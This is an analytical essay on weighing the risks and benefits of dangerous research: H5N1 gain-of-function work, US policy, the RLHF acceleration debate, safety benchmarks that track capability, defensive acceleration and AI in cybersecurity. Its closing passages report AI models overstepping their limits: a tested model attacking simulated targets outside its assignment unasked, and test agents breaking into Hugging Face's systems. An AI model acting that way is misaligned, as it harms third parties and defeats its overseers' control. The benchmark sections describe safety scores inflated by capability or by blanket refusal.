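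Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the H5N1 ferret experiments added little to pandemic preparation. Supporters had hoped the experiments would identify mutations to look for in wild birds, so that health agencies could prepare for the right virus. But a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus. One mutation that researchers had treated as a warning sign turned up in some samples of the 2009 pandemic strain and made it neither deadlier nor more transmissible. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu virus before its pandemic began, and governments were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the ferret experiments.

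Supporters can reasonably reply that Gryphon found gain-of-function data particularly helpful when a virus first emerged, which is when officials have little else to use. Even so, the claim is that the data improve officials' guesses, and nobody has measured by how much.

### What would change the verdict

The best evidence against Lipsitch and Inglesby's accident rate would be a long and complete record without infections. A record of 1,500 laboratory-years with no infection would rule out their rate of 0.2% a year at the usual 95% standard. Thirty laboratories would need 50 years to produce that record. Nobody could ever test Fouchier's figure this way.

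Researchers could test its parts much sooner. Laboratories could run drills to measure how often staff notice a torn glove or a fault in the airflow. If staff nearly always noticed, Fouchier's case would be much stronger, and if they missed one problem in ten, most of his safety margin would disappear. Confidential reporting of near misses, as in aviation, would also provide evidence faster than waiting for infections.

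Different observations would test other parts of the analysis. If health agencies used a mutation from these experiments to recognise a dangerous strain in animals before it spread among people, the claimed benefit would be much more credible. Sending harmless test orders to DNA companies would show how many they let through. For a transmissible vaccine, a rise in *r* during a trial in enclosed animals would be a good reason to stop before any release.

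### American policy since the assessment

The NSABB group recommended an extra review for the small class of experiments that could create a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The US health department adopted such a review in December 2017, when the government ended the three-year funding pause. In May 2024 the White House published a policy covering more microbes and experiments, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025.

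On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and in others without adequate oversight. At home, agencies had to suspend federal funding for such research at least until the new policy was ready. The order also called for a strategy to cover research without federal funding, which existing rules mostly left out. Officials had 90 days to revise the rules on DNA-synthesis screening. The White House missed both deadlines.

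The order's definition is wider than the one the NSABB group proposed. It covers research that could have significant consequences for society and produces any of seven results, such as making a microbe more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Gryphon thought researchers had to study drug resistance, among other traits, before regulators could approve new antiviral drugs. Whether officials stop such studies depends mostly on what they count as a significant consequence. In July 2025 *Science* reported that the NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis.

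Suspending research can be sensible while a government works out its rules, especially if the highest estimates of accident risk might be right. But a suspension does more harm to research the longer it lasts, and a broad one also stops work that Gryphon considered useful and fairly safe. A suspension limited to microbes that could plausibly cause a pandemic would have avoided most of the risk with much less harm to research.

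### Cost, access and secrecy

Gryphon's assessment cost $1.1 million, less than an average NIH grant, which seems cheap for informing a decision that could affect millions of lives. But it covered only flu viruses and coronaviruses, and Casagrande said that modifying other microbes could create similar risks. A full analysis of biotechnology would need many such studies, repeated as the technology changed.

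It is easier to fund the time an assessment takes than to get access to the information it needs. Gryphon had to ask researchers how often they did each experiment, how many animals they infected and how their containment worked, because only the people doing the work knew. Those researchers also had a stake in the assessment's result. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted assessors with no such stake, but an independent assessor can still rely on what interested researchers say if inspectors check some of it. The NSABB group complained that Gryphon's report didn't always make clear how reliable its interview information was.

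Publishing an analysis can create a hazard. To judge the risk from future publications, Gryphon had to work out which dangerous methods were already public and which were not. For flu, it found few that were still unpublished. But a list of the unpublished methods and how useful each would be could help someone looking for a weapon. So could a detailed report on which DNA orders get past screening.

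Keeping the whole analysis secret would make mistakes harder to find. Gryphon's draft was public when Casagrande changed the comparison with the 1918 strain, so outsiders could see that several conclusions had changed with it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, main assumptions and conclusions, but restrict details that would help an attacker more than a critic.

Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues did roughly this with their study of DNA screening. They warned software makers before publishing, and placed the most sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that checks who is asking and why before granting access. This lets specialists repeat the work, although the non-profit has to decide who counts as a specialist, and a malicious insider with good credentials could still obtain the data.

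## Sector analysis of artificial intelligence and computer security

Gryphon could at least compare a modified virus with a natural one, but advanced AI has no natural counterpart. Nobody seems to have tried to assess the whole field on Gryphon's scale. The existing analyses are narrower, each examining whether the world would be better off getting one part of AI sooner, such as faster chips or safety research.

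### Hardware, brain emulation and cognitive enhancement

Bostrom made the earliest detailed attempt, in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. He thinks faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad. Katja Grace summarises his reasons in *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book. Faster hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner and let people build it by brute force, without understanding it well. It would also leave more spare computing power available when somebody found the right software, so the machine might improve too abruptly for anyone to respond. Cheap hardware would let small groups compete, and some of them would be careless. However, an abrupt change makes it more likely that a single group ends up in control, which Bostrom thinks might prevent a dangerous rivalry.

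Some of this has proved accurate. Companies now train AI models with enormous amounts of computing power and understand their inner workings poorly. But small groups haven't caught up with the leaders, because the largest companies increased their spending even faster than hardware became cheaper.

Grace also reports Kenzi Amodei's objection to Bostrom's suggestion that existing hardware was already good enough for most of the ways computers help people communicate and deliberate. Amodei replied that people in the 1960s could have thought the same and would have been wrong. Any analysis of a general-purpose technology faces this problem, because the technology's dangers are often easier to list than the uses nobody has thought of yet.

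Her other objection starts from the fact that astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of any civilisation. Something apparently stops civilisations from spreading through space. It probably isn't runaway AI, since an AI that spread would be visible too. If the obstacle is still ahead of us, it is more likely to be some other danger, perhaps one that superintelligence could prevent, which would be a reason to build it sooner. I don't think this argument is very strong. The obstacle may have been the origin of life, in which case the absence of visible civilisations isn't evidence of a danger ahead. An AI could also destroy its makers without spreading beyond their planet.

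Brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in great detail and running a simulation of it on a computer. It might be safer than other AI because an emulation would behave in familiar ways and inherit human values. Bostrom doubts both advantages, because nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave, and human values are often not very nice. People might also build other AI afterwards, and so face a second dangerous transition.

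In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom makes the more original point that research on brain emulation would probably also lead to *neuromorphic* AI, which borrows principles from the brain without reproducing any person's mind. Two technologies are *coupled* if developing one strongly tends to bring the other, either as a necessary step on the way or as an obvious next step. Emulation and neuromorphic AI are probably coupled because scientists would learn how parts of the brain work long before they could copy a whole one, and engineers could build neuromorphic AI from those partial results. Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI especially dangerous, because its makers might not understand it and it wouldn't have a human's values.

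Coupling can make it harmful to promote a technology that would itself reduce risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Emulation carries a 10% risk, and the later move from emulation to AI a further 15%, for a total of 23.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.85). Promoting emulation therefore lowers the risk if it succeeds, but it could lead to neuromorphic AI instead. If neuromorphic AI carries a 45% risk, promoting emulation does more harm than good once the chance of that outcome is above about 30%. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI was more likely than not to be the result.

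Whether brain emulation should come before advanced AI has become a less urgent question, because emulation is so far behind AI. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. A grant for emulation today would be very unlikely to make it arrive before advanced AI, even if that order would be better.

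Bostrom is keener on cognitive enhancement, which means making people more intelligent, for example through genetic selection. He calls it perhaps the most attractive path to superintelligence. Cleverer people would develop AI faster, but he expects them to speed up safety work even more. Engineers can improve AI by trial and error, but making the first superintelligence safe may require getting it right in advance, which depends more on insight. The drawback is delay, since children born through a programme that began today would not be working as researchers until about 2050.

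Bostrom traces well how technologies affect one another. He says far less about how much any particular programme would change their timing, which a funder also needs to know.

### Whether safety research speeds up the danger

Coupling is also a possible objection to AI safety research. A method that makes AI do what people want may make it safer, but it also makes the AI a better product, which attracts investment and brings more powerful AI sooner.

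The best-known dispute about this concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, for safety reasons. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose success led to a surge in investment.

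Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends the research because he thinks researchers can't make much progress on harder safety problems until they have tried the basic solutions and seen how they fail. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques. He accepts that the work sped up AI, but guesses that his own part in it brought powerful AI forward by only a few days, because companies would soon have adopted RLHF anyway and simpler methods worked nearly as well. He also argues that holding back useful methods would leave people underestimating AI for longer, so investment would come later but more suddenly.

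His main critic was Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but could accept it once it was clear that Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion only 2–5% of the total. He thought this might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka replied that this money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most investment does, which he guessed made it three to five times as harmful. Together their figures imply a speed-up of three to ten weeks.

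McAleese guesses that a year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point. At that rate, losing three days of research (the low estimate) would raise the risk by about 0.008 points, and losing ten weeks (the high estimate) would raise it by about 0.19 points. If the total risk is 10%, RLHF research had to remove more than about a thousandth of it to be worthwhile on the low estimate, or a fiftieth on the high one. The low threshold seems easy to meet, but the high one is demanding, and nobody has measured whether RLHF meets it.

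The evidence on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT is thin. OpenAI had trained one of its earlier models without the full method and its successor with it. Christiano thought comparisons showed a real but modest improvement, though the two models may have differed in other ways. Critics cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in early 2023, as an example of what companies get without RLHF, but they relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

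Another commenter argued that Christiano was being inconsistent, because if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did no good either. Christiano rightly answered that doing something sooner still matters, as it does for most research. But if others would have done the same work later, both its benefit and its harm are smaller. To show that the work was good on balance, he needs a benefit that others wouldn't have provided as quickly. The best candidate is what safety researchers learned from having a working system early, because companies interested only in a better product would probably not have looked for the same things.

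Christiano wants each RLHF project to address a real way in which safety methods could fail, and gives examples of projects that would, such as preventing rare but very harmful mistakes. He doesn't claim that all work on RLHF is good. A funder should therefore judge safety projects one at a time, as the NSABB group did with virus experiments.

### Safety benchmarks that measure ability

To judge safety projects separately, funders need to know whether a project improves safety or just makes AI more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure this for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models.

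They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so they used it as a measure of general capability. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

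| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to get round the refusal | −31% |
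| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability. A company could train a larger model, report better scores on these benchmarks and claim progress on safety. They call this safetywashing, and add that researchers may do something similar in grant applications. They also found it hard to predict from argument alone which benchmarks would track capability.

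Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the choice of scoring method can determine whether a test measures calibration separately from accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between models' Brier scores and their accuracy, but only a 20% correlation between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone.

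The study compares different models, so it doesn't show what a particular method does to a single model. A method that made one model more truthful but no more capable would be a real advance in safety, even if researchers measured it with TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues know this, but expect people to ignore any rule that says to hold the model constant. When a safety benchmark correlates highly with capability, the problem it measures can still be real, but it will probably shrink as AI improves, so a funder's money may add little. The negative correlations are more worrying because they suggest problems that grow. For sycophancy, Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation in models without chat training, which suggests that RLHF isn't the main cause, even though it could encourage sycophancy because people like answers that agree with them.

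In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety property, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models differently. A typical question in BBQ, a widely used bias test, says that Maria and John go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced or may just reason badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

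Desai and colleagues also found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise a refusal score by making the model refuse more, without improving its judgement.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In one test, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.69 on the main score, more than five of the 21 models with valid results. Models' R-Judge scores correlated strongly with their general knowledge (0.71) when safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but weakly (0.16) when only safe records counted. Whether R-Judge measures capability therefore depends on the scoring. On another test, AgentHarm, the safest of 18 models was Llama-3.1-8B,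 a small model and one of the weakest. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent can score as safe because it is unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once on each test, so small differences in rank mean little.

These tests also omit most of what a funder needs to know about severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to the share of tests a model passes. By that measure, a model that gives out one recipe for a weapon scores the same as one that tells one offensive joke. Another review, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), reports preliminary evidence that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more inclined to misbehave. If later work confirms this, a funder can't count on more capable AI to solve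 the remaining safety problems.

### Choosing which applications to speed up

A funder could choose particular uses of technology to bring forward, instead of sorting research into safety and capability. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed this in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls his approach *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, describes it as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension, such as slowing down, going faster and maximising safety.

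Buterin's two main criteria are that a technology should make defence easier relative to attack and that it should not give a central authority more power. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and public tools for checking claims qualify. He thinks that societies where defence is easy tend to be freer, and contrasts seafaring islands with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. This contrast is weak evidence, since Britain and Japan were islands that built empires by conquest.

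The two criteria can also conflict. Screening DNA orders works best if governments make it compulsory, which a strict reading of the second criterion would rule out. Buterin would presumably weigh one against the other, but a funder would then have to judge how much central control to accept for a given gain in safety, and people will disagree about that even when they share the same view of the technology.

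The most serious criticism of Buterin's optimism concerns superintelligence. His optimism depends partly on cases such as smog and the ozone layer, where people fixed the problems that earlier technology had caused, but only after years of visible damage. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence could kill everyone, nobody would be left to fix it. Buterin says that AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and calls for unusual care. Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto* describes a follow-up from January 2025 in which he returned to the problem. According to Coinlive, he now wanted to make users, providers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and to build a worldwide "soft pause" into computer hardware, which would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. This goes well beyond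 speeding up defences, and suggests that Buterin doesn't expect them to be ready in time without such measures.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research group, apply a similar idea to AI in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They look for applications that would help people deal with threats to humanity's survival and that someone could deliberately develop sooner. Their candidates include tools that improve forecasts and judgement, tools that help rivals negotiate and keep agreements, and tools aimed at a particular danger, such as AI that does safety research. A funder could speed up their development by collecting training data, designing better interfaces or paying for computing power. They argue that even a small speed-up could matter if it brought a protective tool into use before the danger arose.

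This is a better guide for a funder than "support AI safety", because it covers timing as well as value. But coupling is again the weak point. Suppose a danger would arrive in month 36 and a protective tool in month 40. A programme that brings the tool forward by six months, to month 34, will still deliver it too late if the same work brings the danger forward by three months, to month 33. AI that automates safety research seems particularly prone to this problem, since most of the skills involved, such as writing code and running experiments, also make AI more powerful. A negotiation tool has less in common with the danger, although a tool that is good at finding agreement may also be good at manipulation.

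### The presumption that progress is good

All of these proposals require somebody to pick technologies. Some people think humans are so bad at this that they should assume progress is good unless they have a strong reason to think otherwise. Beckstead started from this position in the post containing his model of AI development. He wrote that Open Philanthropy thought its ability to predict such matters was very limited and generally presumed that economic and technological development was positive.

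Open Philanthropy explained the presumption in another post. Some dangers, such as asteroids and natural pandemics, only become easier to deal with as technology advances. Even where progress creates a danger, faster progress shortens the wait for the remedy. Many of the worst dangers are probably ones nobody has imagined, and a richer world with better tools would be better prepared for those too. Finally, people rarely know exactly what they would do with extra time.

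The argument about remedies resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, in which doubling the speed of progress halves the time at risk. The argument holds only if the remedy speeds up as much as the danger. If the remedy is a law or treaty that takes 10 years to negotiate once the danger is obvious, faster technology makes the period without protection start sooner but doesn't shorten it.

Open Philanthropy also named an exception. Slower development could be safer if people had identified a danger before it was technically possible and had a promising plan to avert it. Open Philanthropy knew of no compelling example. The case for slowing AI is largely a claim that AI has become such an example. People identified the danger long ago, but they still disagree about whether anyone has a promising plan.

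More recent advocates of speed go further. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down is a form of murder, because people will die whom AI would have saved. Buterin was responding to this manifesto, according to Fortune (2023). If AI would save those people, delay does cause their deaths, but Andreessen doesn't say how to weigh them against the deaths AI might cause, which is what the dispute is about. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that full automation is coming whatever anyone chooses, and that people can only hasten it or stand aside. They have a commercial interest in this view, which, like the completion conjecture, leaves the timing open.

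The presumption seems right for most research, where a funder has no specific reason for concern. It is weaker where the possible harm is very large. In the earlier example of 1,000 technologies, critics warned about 230. Stopping them all would avoid 40 bad technologies but lose 190 good ones, which is worth it only if the harm from each bad one is more than about five times the benefit from each good one. Few technologies are that harmful, but an engineered pandemic or an uncontrolled superintelligence would be far worse.

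### Who gains when AI finds flaws in software

There is already evidence on some of these questions in computer security. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws in programs, so a better tool for finding flaws helps both. In the earlier model, better tools eventually favoured the defender, but only because she repaired each flaw as soon as she found it. In reality, who gains depends on how fast people repair flaws, who gets the tool first and how much it costs to use.

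Fixing software flaws is slow mainly because people have to install the fixes. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry attack used two months later, but the attack still disabled more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018–19, but only five days in 2023. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of flaws in the devices that connect them to the internet, and took a median of 32 days to do so. If AI speeds up attacks further without speeding up the installation of fixes, it will help attackers.

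AI can repair software flaws as well as find them. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 a task. Real flaws may be harder, since these were designed to be found. Still, the results suggest that writing repairs need not be the slow part of fixing software for much longer.

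Finding flaws before attackers do helps defenders only if they can repair them in time. Suppose an AI tool finds 1,000 flaws in a widely used program, and its maintainers can repair ten a day. If they get the tool 60 days before attackers do, 400 flaws will still be open when the attackers get it. If they could repair 20 a day, they would finish with ten days to spare. A funder might therefore do more good by paying maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, than by paying for a better tool for finding flaws.

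The cost of an attack matters most for small organisations. An attack that takes $10,000 worth of expert time is not worth using to steal $1,000 from a dental practice. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the attack becomes worthwhile, and the practice probably has nobody on its staff who can respond. Defences that prevent flaws would help such organisations more than tools that find them. Google began writing new parts of its Android phone software in programming languages that prevent a common class of memory errors. The share of Android's security flaws that came from those errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Such languages are of very little use to an attacker, so a funder can be more confident about them than about a tool for finding flaws.

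AI is quickly getting better at cyberattacks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that recent models did better on the institute's test tasks than the earlier trend predicted. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The public version refuses advanced computer security requests.

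Limiting the stronger model to a group of testers is meant to give defenders a head start, and is probably better than releasing everything at once. Its value depends on how many flaws the testers can repair before another developer releases a similar model without the restrictions. Meanwhile, a hospital or volunteer maintainer outside the group gets a weaker tool. OpenAI says it will widen access, which should help as long as the new users are mostly defenders. A funder could best judge the policy by checking how many of the flaws the testers found now have repairs, and how many computers have installed them.

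The restriction is also based on the assumption that the danger comes from the people using the model. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the UK institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's filters for cyber requests turned off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack, unasked, on simulated targets outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. Because the tests were simulated and the public version has the filters, these figures don't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use.

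But something similar had already happened outside a simulation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. No list of approved customers could have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing the agents internally. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped plans to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.
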